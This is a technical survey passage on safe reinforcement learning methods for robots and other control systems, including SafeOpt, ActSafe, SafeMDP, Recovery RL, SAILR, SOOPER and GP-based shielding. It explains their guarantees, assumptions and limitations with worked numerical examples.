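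Measurement error makes the set stop even earlier. If the operator can learn each value only to within $\varepsilon$, one round of growth adds the settings $x'$ for which

$$f(x)-\varepsilon-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$$

for some $x$ already in the set. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the dial gets no further than 0.95. Sui and colleagues use the term "reachable set" for everything that repeated rounds can add. Because no safe algorithm with this accuracy could certify anything more, they compare SafeOpt with the best setting in the reachable set and not with the best setting overall.

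The choice of $L$ strongly affects how much each measurement certifies as safe. The steepest true slope up to setting 1 is 2, and with $L=2$ the first measurement would certify everything up to 1. With $L=8$, each measurement would cover only a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. With $L=1$, the first measurement would certify everything up to 2, including the resonant settings that could wreck the machine.

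### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt calculates the lowest plausible values with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated, and the correlation usually decreases with distance. Given measurements, the process provides a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every point.

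For example, suppose the prediction everywhere is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 before any measurements. A precise measurement of 1 at one setting changes the prediction to 0.9 ± 0.44 at settings whose correlation with the measured setting is 0.9. The prediction becomes 0.5 ± 0.87 where the correlation is 0.5, and it doesn't change at uncorrelated settings.

The plausible values at $x$ lie within $\kappa_t$ standard deviations of the prediction. Sui and colleagues use

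$$\kappa_t^2=2B+300\,I_t\,\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of error. The constant $B$ limits how irregular the true function may be, as measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel. $I_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements could reveal about the function. If the true function respects $B$, all the intervals are correct at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

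These intervals are extremely wide. After 100 trials with $\delta=0.05$, $\kappa_t$ is above 360 even if $I_t$ is only 1, whereas statisticians normally use about two standard deviations for a single 95% interval. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious intervals slow the algorithm considerably.

At each trial, SafeOpt chooses from two groups of certified settings. One contains the settings that could still be the best. The other contains the "expanders", which would allow another setting to be certified if their true value were as high as the data allow. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval in either group. Like Murali and colleagues' rover, it uses pessimistic estimates to decide what is safe and optimistic ones to find where the safe set might grow.

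By the main theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable set. While the certified set stays the same, the intervals of the expanders keep shrinking. Once they are all narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next measurement enlarges the set or the set already contains everything reachable. But the theorem's upper bound on the number of trials is loose. For 100 reachable settings, measurement noise of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the bound is more than 100 billion trials.

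SafeOpt can also certify a setting directly when its own interval lies entirely above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) extends this by using only the Gaussian process to choose trials. It criticises most earlier methods for dividing the range of settings into a grid and relying on an additional critical constant.

### From settings to moving machines

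An engineer can use SafeOpt to tune a policy's parameters. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that this works only for policies with a handful of parameters, such as the simple controllers common in industry. The paper's own policy is a neural network with 750,000 parameters.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used a Gaussian process to model how a system moves, and certified states instead of settings. A state is safe if it lies in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings the system back to its target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which here measures how far the system is from rest. If its value falls at every step from every state below some level, under every plausible model, then a system that starts below that level stays below it.

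For example, a robot balancing a pole may have a policy that should reduce the tilt by a fifth at each step. From a tilt of 10 degrees, the model predicts 8 degrees, give or take 1.5, so the tilt shrinks even in the worst case. From 20 degrees it predicts 16, give or take 5, so the tilt could grow to 21. The robot can therefore explore tilts up to 10 degrees if the smaller tilts also shrink in the worst case. The data it collects make the model more accurate at larger tilts. When the uncertainty at 20 degrees falls to 3, the worst case becomes 19, and the robot can explore that tilt too if the tilts below it also shrink in the worst case.

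One drawback, noted by As and colleagues, is that the method assumes a generative simulator, which can produce the result of any action in any state on request. On a real robot, someone would have to reset the pole to the requested tilt before each measurement. The check also takes a lot of computation. A computer can't test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. With 100 points per variable, a pole described by its tilt and speed needs 10,000 points, but a machine with 12 variables needs $10^{24}$. Another limitation is that the method guarantees stability, which is not the same as staying within a cost budget.

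### How ActSafe certifies a new policy

ActSafe applies the loop to whole policies and an expected-cost budget $d$, without a simulator or resets to chosen states. The next state is

$$s_{t+1}=f^*(s_t,a_t)+w_t,$$

where $f^*$ is an unknown function and $w_t$ is random noise. The agent knows the reward and cost of every state and action, so it only has to learn how the system moves. The proofs make four main assumptions:

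- The dynamics $f^*$ and the cost have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_c$, and every policy is continuous.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation $\sigma_w$ everywhere.
- The agent starts with at least one safe policy.
- The irregularity of $f^*$ has a known limit $B$, as in SafeOpt, so the Gaussian process intervals are reliable.

After episode $n$, the set of plausible models $\mathcal M_n$ contains the functions that have stayed inside the intervals after every episode so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst of them, $P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi;f)$. A new policy $\pi$ joins the certified set if the set already contains a policy $\pi'$ with

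$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

Here $D$ limits how much more the new policy can cost. It takes the place of $L\,|x-x'|$ in SafeOpt. For episodes of $H$ steps with a cost of at most $C$ per step,

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C\}+HC\,\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w,\,1\}\Big],$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the actions that the two policies choose in state $s_t$. The first term covers the cost of the different action itself. The second covers everything that might follow from ending up in a different state. Noise makes this term smaller because, if the two actions lead to nearly the same place, random variation hides most of the difference.

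The safety proof is by induction. The first policies are safe by assumption. The true cost of each new policy is at most $J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')$. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, this is at most $P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')$, which the rule keeps within $d$. All later policies are therefore safe too, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

ActSafe's safety theorem allows a baseline that uses the whole budget, but the set cannot grow from such a baseline because it leaves no room for $D$. Even with a margin, each round of growth may be tiny. For example, the corridor policy has a margin of 0.08 and a shift of 40 steps. If $C$, $L_c$ and $L_f$ all equal 1, the noise is 0.1, and a new policy's speed differs by $\Delta$ at every step, $D$ is about $16{,}000\,\Delta$. The speed may therefore differ by no more than 0.000005 metres per second, even if the agent knows the corridor policy's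 cost exactly.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement. Their practical version drops $D$ and permits any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. It is still safe if the true dynamics are among the models, and it lets the agent make larger changes when the data support them.

### ActSafe's exploration phase and stopping theorem

For the first $n^*$ episodes, ActSafe ignores reward. It runs the certified policy whose path goes through the most uncertain states and actions:

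$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in S_n}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

Here $S_n$ is the certified set and $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the uncertainty about the next state. Because the states a policy would visit are uncertain, the agent plans optimistically, using the plausible model under which the policy would be most informative.

This phase, like DOPE's bonus for rarely tried actions, addresses the problem that an agent pursuing reward from the start might never collect the data needed to certify a better policy. Earlier log-barrier methods, including Ni and Kamgarpour's, have this problem, according to As and colleagues.

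The set that the agent can hope to reach is defined much as in SafeOpt. A policy is reachable in one round if some policy $\pi'$ in the starting set satisfies $J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d-\varepsilon$, and $j$ rounds give the set $\mathcal R_j$. The stopping theorem states that exploration has lasted long enough when

$$\frac{n^*}{\kappa_{n^*}^4\,I_{n^*}}\ \ge\ G\,\frac{(j+1)\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

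The constant $G$ depends on the noise, the number of state variables and the largest possible reward and cost. The agent then picks the certified policy with the highest worst-case reward, and that policy's true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal R_j$.

The proof uses the fact that if a policy visits only states and actions that the model predicts well, all plausible models give it nearly the same cost. The exploration rule always picks the most uncertain certified policy, so once that policy is predictable, the other certified policies are too. The pessimistic costs are then within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, and every policy reachable in one round joins the set. The agent repeats this for each further round.

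The theorem shows that exploration can end after a finite number of episodes, but that number is far too large to use as a schedule. For 40-step episodes, $H^6$ alone is about 4 billion. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by at least 64, and halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples it. The left side also has to keep growing with $n^*$, which requires $I_n$ to grow slowly, as it does for common smooth kernels.

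### Replacing the worst case with a sample

Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is usually impossible, so ActSafe's experiments approximate it. Vignola and colleagues replace the full set with $M$ random functions drawn from the Gaussian process before learning starts. They require a policy to meet a slightly stricter budget under every one of them:

$$J_c(\pi;f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad \Delta_\zeta=\frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,H^2C}{\sigma_w}.$$

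Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables. If at least one of the sampled functions is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, any policy's cost under that function is within $\Delta_\zeta$ of its true cost. Every policy that passes the test is therefore safe, and the agent does not need to identify the accurate sample.

After each episode, the agent clips every sampled function to fit inside the latest intervals. As long as the true function lies inside these intervals, clipping never moves a sample farther from it, so the accurate sample stays accurate.

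The hard part is drawing enough samples. The required number is

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))},$$

where $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. Suppose this probability is 1%, $B$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A system with one state variable then needs about 490 samples, and one with four needs about 2.2 billion. The probability would normally be much smaller than 1%. With the numbers from the 40-step shift, $\Delta_\zeta$ fits within the margin of 0.08 only if $\zeta$ is below 0.000005, and hardly any random function stays that close to zero.

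Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as conservative and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments. In the main ones, they also drew a new prediction at every step instead of following complete functions, and their theory does not cover drawing predictions this way.

The method assumes more about the baseline than ActSafe does. At least one policy must stay below the budget by a fixed margin under every model that seems possible before learning, not only in the real world. This assumption ensures that the agent always has a certified policy to run.

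Vignola and colleagues also change how the agent explores. In each episode, it runs the certified policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose total uncertainty is above a threshold. It gives up some reward for information only when the most promising certified policy is not uncertain enough. ActSafe, by contrast, ignores reward throughout its exploration phase, and Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward.

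The agent also uses the threshold to decide when to stop. Once no certified policy is uncertain enough to meet the threshold, the models agree closely about all of them. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes, on the order of $I^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $I$ is the most information that the data collected by then could provide. The final policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable one.

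A policy counts as reachable if a continuous path of policies connects it to the starting set and every policy on the path has a cost at least $\xi$ below the budget. If the safest path to a better policy has a smallest margin of 0.05, an agent with $\xi=0.02$ can reach that policy, but an agent with $\xi=0.1$ cannot. More samples and data permit a smaller $\xi$, but they do not help if every path crosses unsafe policies.

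### Where growth stops

Yang and colleagues ask how large a safe region can become once the agent has used all the information available to it. They consider systems without noise and a stricter kind of safety, in which no state may ever break a constraint. Their uncertain model lists every next state that might follow from each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs for which every listed next state satisfies the constraints and forms a pair in the zone with at least one action. An agent that stays in the zone can continue forever without breaking a constraint.

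The first proof shows that the agent needs some form of continuity. To enlarge a zone that is already as large as the model allows, the agent has to rule out some next states for actions outside the zone. All its data come from inside the zone, so they can help only if continuity links them to the actions outside.

Their algorithm then alternates between finding the largest feasible zone for the current model and ruling out next states in that model. Inside the zone, it tries every action and keeps only the next state that occurs. Outside the zone, it uses the Lipschitz constant to limit the possible next states. If a push of 1.0 moved a cart to position 3 and the constant is 2, a push of 1.1 from the same state must move it to between 2.8 and 3.2, so the algorithm removes all other next states for that push. This assumes, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did, that the agent can start from any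 state it chooses.

The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain, so with finitely many states and actions the process must end. Yang and colleagues call the end point, where neither the zone nor the model can improve the other, an equilibrium. If the safe region has several separate parts, the agent normally finds only the one it started in and would have to start inside another part to explore it.

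Finding the most precise model exactly is too slow, because it would mean solving a well-known problem with no known efficient method. The practical algorithm therefore uses a simpler test that fails to rule out some impossible next states. The algorithm is still limited to small problems, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested how the assumed Lipschitz constant affects the growth of the safe set in a simulated task with a position, a velocity and a push. The true constant was 1.73.

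| Assumed constant | Rounds before growth stopped | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

An increase from 1.90 to 2.00 cut the result from everything to almost nothing. Each round depends on the data from the one before, so the process stops if the first few rounds add too little. The agent's starting knowledge had a similar effect. It found 0.4% of the zone when it knew the exact dynamics within a distance of 1 from rest, and all of the zone when it knew them within a distance of 2. On a pendulum task, the zone covered about half of the maximum at best guess, and less than a tenth when the assumed constant rose from 3 to 4.

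Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an assumed constant that is too high and lowering it until the zone is a useful size, without going below the true value. An agent that does not know the true value cannot be sure when to stop. They suggest estimating the true value statistically from existing data, which makes the guarantee depend on that estimate.

### Assumptions that neural networks do not meet

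The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long. For tasks with camera images or many sensors, both ActSafe and Vignola and colleagues' method instead use a group of neural networks, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty.

The safety proofs require the true dynamics to lie within the intervals. For a Gaussian process, this follows from the limit $B$ on how irregular the dynamics are, although in practice someone has to guess that limit. There is no similar theorem for an ensemble, whose networks learn from the same data and can all make the same mistake. As and colleagues note that their results extend to any model with reliable intervals and that methods exist for adjusting a network's intervals. However, those adjustments are based on data from states the agent has already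 visited.

A network with random initial weights also cannot certify a first policy. In ActSafe's camera experiments, the agent therefore had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, in which unsafe behaviour did not count against it. ActSafe compares this to collecting data under supervision. The guarantee of safety from the first episode does not apply to the warm-up.

The neural version of ActSafe replaces the worst-case cost with a penalty, adding $\lambda$ times the disagreement to the cost of each step. A large enough $\lambda$ makes this a true overestimate, but As and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by hand. They searched for a policy with a log-barrier method, which keeps every step of the search within the limit only if its estimates of costs and gradients are unbiased. They acknowledge that they cannot formally meet this condition.

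Vignola and colleagues state that their neural version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it. It uses five networks, whereas the theory might require billions of samples, and it learns the rewards and costs that the theory treats as known.

Yang and colleagues point out that an agent remains safe when its model is wrong, as long as the model predicts an outcome at least as bad as the real one. The danger comes when the model predicts a better outcome than the real one. For example, if all five networks underestimate how far a robot skids on a wet floor, they will all predict that a fast turn is safe, and the error will become apparent only when the robot makes the turn.

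## Proofs that depend on returning to safety or handing control back to the baseline

Recovery methods judge an action by what the agent could do next. The agent may try something new if it could still return to a safe state afterwards, or if a trusted policy could take over and finish within the cost limit. For example, a robot that takes a wet corner too fast because its model was wrong may still be able to steer out of the skid. The proofs require less certainty about the new behaviour but more about the recovery. They are strongest when engineers supply the recovery policy and weakest when the agent has to learn it, because the agent learns partly from failures.

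### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel imagine an operator who may recall the robot at any moment. The agent has a home state and a set of possible models of the world, each with a probability. An exploration policy $\pi$ is safe at level $p$ if some return policy $\pi_{\text{ret}}$ satisfies

$$P(\text{the robot gets home}\mid \pi \text{ until the recall, then } \pi_{\text{ret}})\ \ge\ p.$$

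The recall comes at a random time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it comes after about 100 steps on average.

Small counterexamples rule out simpler definitions of safety. Labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe ignores how often the agent visits that state or takes that action. If a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each time a robot crosses it, the robot has a 99% chance of surviving one crossing but only a 37% chance of surviving 100.

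The robot must also be able to tell which way leads home. Suppose a chamber has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot can't tell which is which. If it guesses, it will fall into the pit half of the time, even though a way home exists.

Planning with the average of the possible models fails too. Suppose a ramp is either clear or blocked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to climb it succeeds half the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly include a success. In reality, if the first attempt fails, the ramp is blocked and the other nine will fail too.

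Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent plans with the average model after all, but subtracts a penalty at each step for disagreement among the models:

$$u(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ \bar P(s')-P(s')\big)\big],$$

where $P(s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ in one of the models and $\bar P(s')$ is the average over all of them. Suppose a last step home succeeds with probability 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in another, and otherwise lands the robot in a ditch. If the models are equally likely, the true chance is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.2, so the agent counts on only 0.5. It first finds the return policy with the highest such score, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the score above $p$.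 Every policy that passes is safe, but the agent also rejects some safe ones.

### Why a harmless state can be a trap

The grid below shows heights in metres. A rover can drive down any step but can climb at most 0.4 metres between neighbouring squares.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 (home) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **2** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Nothing in square A2 can damage the rover, but both ways out are one-metre climbs, so it could never leave. C2 also lies below a drop that the rover cannot climb back up, but it can go round through D2, D1 and C1, where no climb is higher than 0.3 metres.

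*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that extends SafeOpt to agents that have to travel between measurements. From a certified set $S$, the agent may expand only to states in

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)\ \cap\ R^{\text{reach}}(S)\ \cap\ R^{\text{ret}}(S).$$

The data must show that the state is safe, and the agent must be able to step into it from $S$ and return to $S$ through states that the data also show to be safe. In the grid, C2 stays off limits until the rover has certified the climbs through D2 and D1, and A2 stays off limits permanently.

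SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where every action leads and is unsure only whether the step is safe. Planning therefore takes much less computation than in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which solves a large linear programme at every step. The starting set can be a single state if some action leads back to it. By the main theorem, which makes the same smoothness assumptions as SafeOpt, the agent never takes an unsafe step, with probability at least $1-\delta$. After finitely many measurements, it has also certified everything that any algorithm with its measurement accuracy could safely reach.

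The SafeMDP experiment simulated a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars from a height map, with a crater that a rover can enter but not leave. In 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that required a return route but ignored slopes treated every square as reachable, drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe step.

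The theorem does not cover this run, because the researchers replaced the theorem's wide confidence intervals with intervals of 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. They left some safety margin by limiting slopes to 25 degrees, although the rover can climb 30.

### Learning to recover

SafeMDP can look for return routes because it is given a model of where actions lead. Without one, the agent has to learn which situations it can recover from. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that returns the robot to its starting position. The reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go from each state. When the estimate is too low, the agent aborts the attempt before it enters a state it cannot return from. In the experiments, this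 reduced unsafe actions and the number of times a person had to reset the robot. But the value function is learned, so it can be wrong about states where the reset policy has had little practice.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, consider a full reset impractical for many tasks. Their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that is safe enough. A second network, called a safety critic, estimates the risk of each action:

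$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma_{\text{risk}}^t\,c(s_t)\Big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the robot breaks a rule, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy acts whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

The critic and the recovery policy first train on previously collected data that includes constraint violations. People may have staged these violations under supervision, or the robot may have committed them during other tasks. The robot therefore commits fewer violations while learning the new task, but someone had to allow the earlier ones.

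The task policy also has to learn from the steps where it is overruled. Suppose it proposes to drive off a ledge and the recovery policy brakes instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the proposed action together with what happened after the braking, so the task policy learns that steering for the ledge brings the robot to a halt. If they recorded only the braking, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might repeat it indefinitely.

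Thananjeyan and colleagues state that this protects the robot if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Both are neural networks, so neither condition is guaranteed. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ can also make distant dangers look small. At 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as a risk of 0.12, which is below a threshold of 0.2. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the critic estimates the actual probability of a violation.

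### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume neither a backup policy nor old records, and their agent receives only a signal when it fails. They train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure by raising its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already in the records. This makes rarely tried actions look riskier than they are.

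Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate of the action's risk. If the risk is too high, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the least risky one it has drawn. The procedure has no step for returning the robot to safety, so the agent can only choose among actions its current policy suggests.

The agent updates its policy inside a trust region of radius $\delta$, as in CPO. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure satisfies

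$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here the budget $d$ is a probability of failure, $\zeta$ is the sampling error and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The last term is CPO's worst-case violation, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage in any state. In principle, a large enough $\Delta$ cancels this violation. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.01, $\Delta$ would have to be at least 14 times $\epsilon$, and a critic that pessimistic might leave the agent with very few policies to choose from.

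Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, in finite problems where the designer tightens the limit at a suitable rate, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Training four times as long would then at most double the bound on failures. They acknowledge that an agent that learns what failure is only by failing must fail at least a few times. Even with a limit of zero, their agent failed quite often early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

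### Comparing each action with the baseline

A known baseline removes the need for this first round of failures. SAILR, the algorithm of Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compares the risk of each proposed action with the risk of letting the baseline $\pi_0$ act instead. The baseline steps in when

$$Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,\pi_0)>\eta,$$

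where $Q_c$ is the estimated chance of a later failure if the baseline controls everything after this step. In a state where even the baseline has a 30% chance of failing, an action with a 30.05% chance can still be acceptable, because an intervention would hardly help.

These small increases can add up over a run. If the estimates are exact, the identity behind CPO limits the total added risk to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0.001$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 10 percentage points.

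SAILR trains the learning policy on a modified problem without a cost limit. In this problem, any action that would trigger the baseline ends the run with a reward of −1, so the agent learns to avoid such actions and any standard learning algorithm will do. If the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the modified problem, then

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\text{int}}(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad J_c(\hat\pi)\le J_c(\pi_0)+\varepsilon,$$

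where $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy and $P_{\text{int}}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the baseline would interrupt it at some point. By the second inequality, the trained policy is nearly as safe as the baseline even after engineers switch the interventions off. The baseline has to be safe only from the starting state. The proof also assumes that a failure is permanent and that the agent earns nothing after it.

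The first inequality bounds how much reward the agent can lose. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. If the baseline would interrupt the best policy on 1% of runs, the agent may lose up to 2 points. If it would interrupt half of the runs, the bound is uninformative because it allows a loss of 100. The agent can use its data to refine the intervention rule, but Wendl and colleagues object that Wagener and colleagues give no formal conditions under which the interruptions become rare.

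### SOOPER's running total

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, uses the baseline in a similar way but keeps track of a cost budget. Before action $a_t$, it calculates

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the learning policy acts. Otherwise the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode.

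Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the first step cost 4. If the estimate for the second action is 6, the total is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 10.3 and the baseline takes over.

This rule lets the learning policy use whatever part of the budget the baseline would leave unused. The agent also only has to estimate the cost of taking one new action and then following a fixed policy, rather than the long-term cost of its own changing policy.

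To make $Q_n$ pessimistic, the agent predicts costs with its average model and adds $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty at every step. The theorem uses

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\kappa}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is the highest cost per step (or a constant of the kernel, if that is larger), $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $\kappa$ is the width of the confidence intervals in standard deviations and $\sigma_w$ is the noise. With $\bar C=1$, a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, $\kappa=2$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of just 0.001 in one step would then add 6 to the predicted cost. Under a budget of 10, the baseline would take over almost immediately until the model became extremely accurate.

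### SOOPER's safety theorem and a gap in its proof

The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of every episode is within the budget. The proof is by induction. The baseline is safe from the start. Before each action by the learning policy, the agent checks that taking the action and then following the baseline would keep the expected cost within the budget, so it can hand control to the baseline at the next step. If it never hands over control, the accumulated cost never reaches the budget.

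However, the proof has a gap when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the budget is 10, there is no discounting and the agent's estimates are exact. The agent's first action incurs no cost and leads to one of two states with equal probability. From there, the baseline would incur a cost of 7 in the first state or 12 in the second. The average is 9.5, which is within the budget, so the action is allowed. In the second state, the baseline takes over and the total cost is 12. In the first, the learning policy can continue and use the remaining slack, for a total of, say, 9.9. The expected cost is then 10.95, which is over the budget.

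The proof bounds the cost of a handover by an average over all possible next states, but the agent hands over only in the worse ones, so the actual cost can exceed the bound. If the estimates are reliable, the excess is at most the average amount by which one unlucky step just before a handover raises the forecast cost. The excess matters little for a machine that behaves almost predictably, but more when a single step can change the expected cost a lot, as when a robot enters an aisle that may or may not be crowded.

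### Practising in a model that ends at the handover

SOOPER's agent improves its policy in runs simulated with its learned model, where accidents do no harm. These runs have no cost limit. Each one ends when the agent proposes an action that would trigger the baseline, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from that point.

This final reward replaces SAILR's fixed penalty of −1. Suppose a shortcut would trigger the baseline, which would then deliver 2 parcels. The agent learns to take a permitted route if one delivers 5 parcels, but to let the baseline take over if every permitted route delivers only 1. A fixed penalty could teach the agent to avoid the baseline even when handing over control is better.

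Like DOPE, SOOPER also adds a bonus to the reward so that the agent collects the data needed to show that better policies are safe. At each step, the bonus is

$$(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|,$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty. The first weight covers mistakes about how well a policy will perform, and the second covers reward lost because the baseline took over unnecessarily. As the agent visits uncertain states, $Q_n$ falls towards the true cost and more policies pass the test.

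### SOOPER's regret theorem

The second theorem bounds the reward lost over all $N$ episodes, including the early ones:

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \mathcal O\big(I^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $I$ is the most information that about $N\log N$ observations could provide. If $I$ hardly grows, the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks to a tenth after 100 times as many episodes. If $I$ grows as fast as the seventh root of $N$, the bound no longer shows that the average loss shrinks at all.

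To prove this, Wendl and colleagues split the loss into the part caused by planning with an imperfect model and the part caused by the baseline's interruptions. They show that model uncertainty bounds both parts and that the bonus is large enough to cover them.

Both theorems assume Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are. The baseline must be safe in every model that seems possible before learning starts. Its cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy.

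That last condition is easy to break. Suppose the budget is 10 and, after entering the loading yard, the best policy would incur a cost of 8, while the baseline would incur 12 because it handles the yard badly. The test adds the baseline's 12, so the agent can never enter, however much data it has. Wendl and colleagues note that in such cases SOOPER converges to the best policy from which this baseline could always take over within the budget.

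The constants in the regret proof are also enormous. The proof relies on learning about the best policy's actions from data on the baseline's actions, so the baseline must vary what it does. This introduces the factor $e^{D^2/(2\sigma_a^2)}$, where $D$ is the range of possible actions and $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the baseline's choices. For a steering command between −1 and 1, the factor is about 3,000 if $\sigma_a$ is 0.5, and about $5\times10^{21}$ if it is 0.2. The bonus in the theorem contains the same factor and also depends on how much slack the best policy leaves, which the agent cannot know before finding that policy.

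In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks, as ActSafe does. Wendl and colleagues report that this version stayed within its cost limits in simulation and on a small race car, but the theorems do not explain this result.

### Checking the whole way back

SOOPER limits the average cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets the stricter goal that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the system never enters an unsafe state during a run. This must hold even though the agent does not know the system's dynamics in advance and they may be nonlinear.

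The method needs a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while this controller is running. For a pole balanced on a cart, the set might be a small range of angles and speeds around the upright position. The learning policy may take the system outside this region as long as the backup controller can return it within $N$ steps.

At each step, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the learning policy chose the next action and the backup controller chose the rest. The prediction for each future step is an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. The learning policy acts only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe area and the last one is also inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts for that step. Unlike SOOPER's baseline, the backup controller can return control to the learning policy as soon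 as the check passes again.

The safety theorem assumes that the system starts in the invariant set. If the chance of an error at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the chance of any error in the run is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. A run of 1,000 steps with $\epsilon_t=0.00001$ at every step is therefore safe with probability at least 99%.

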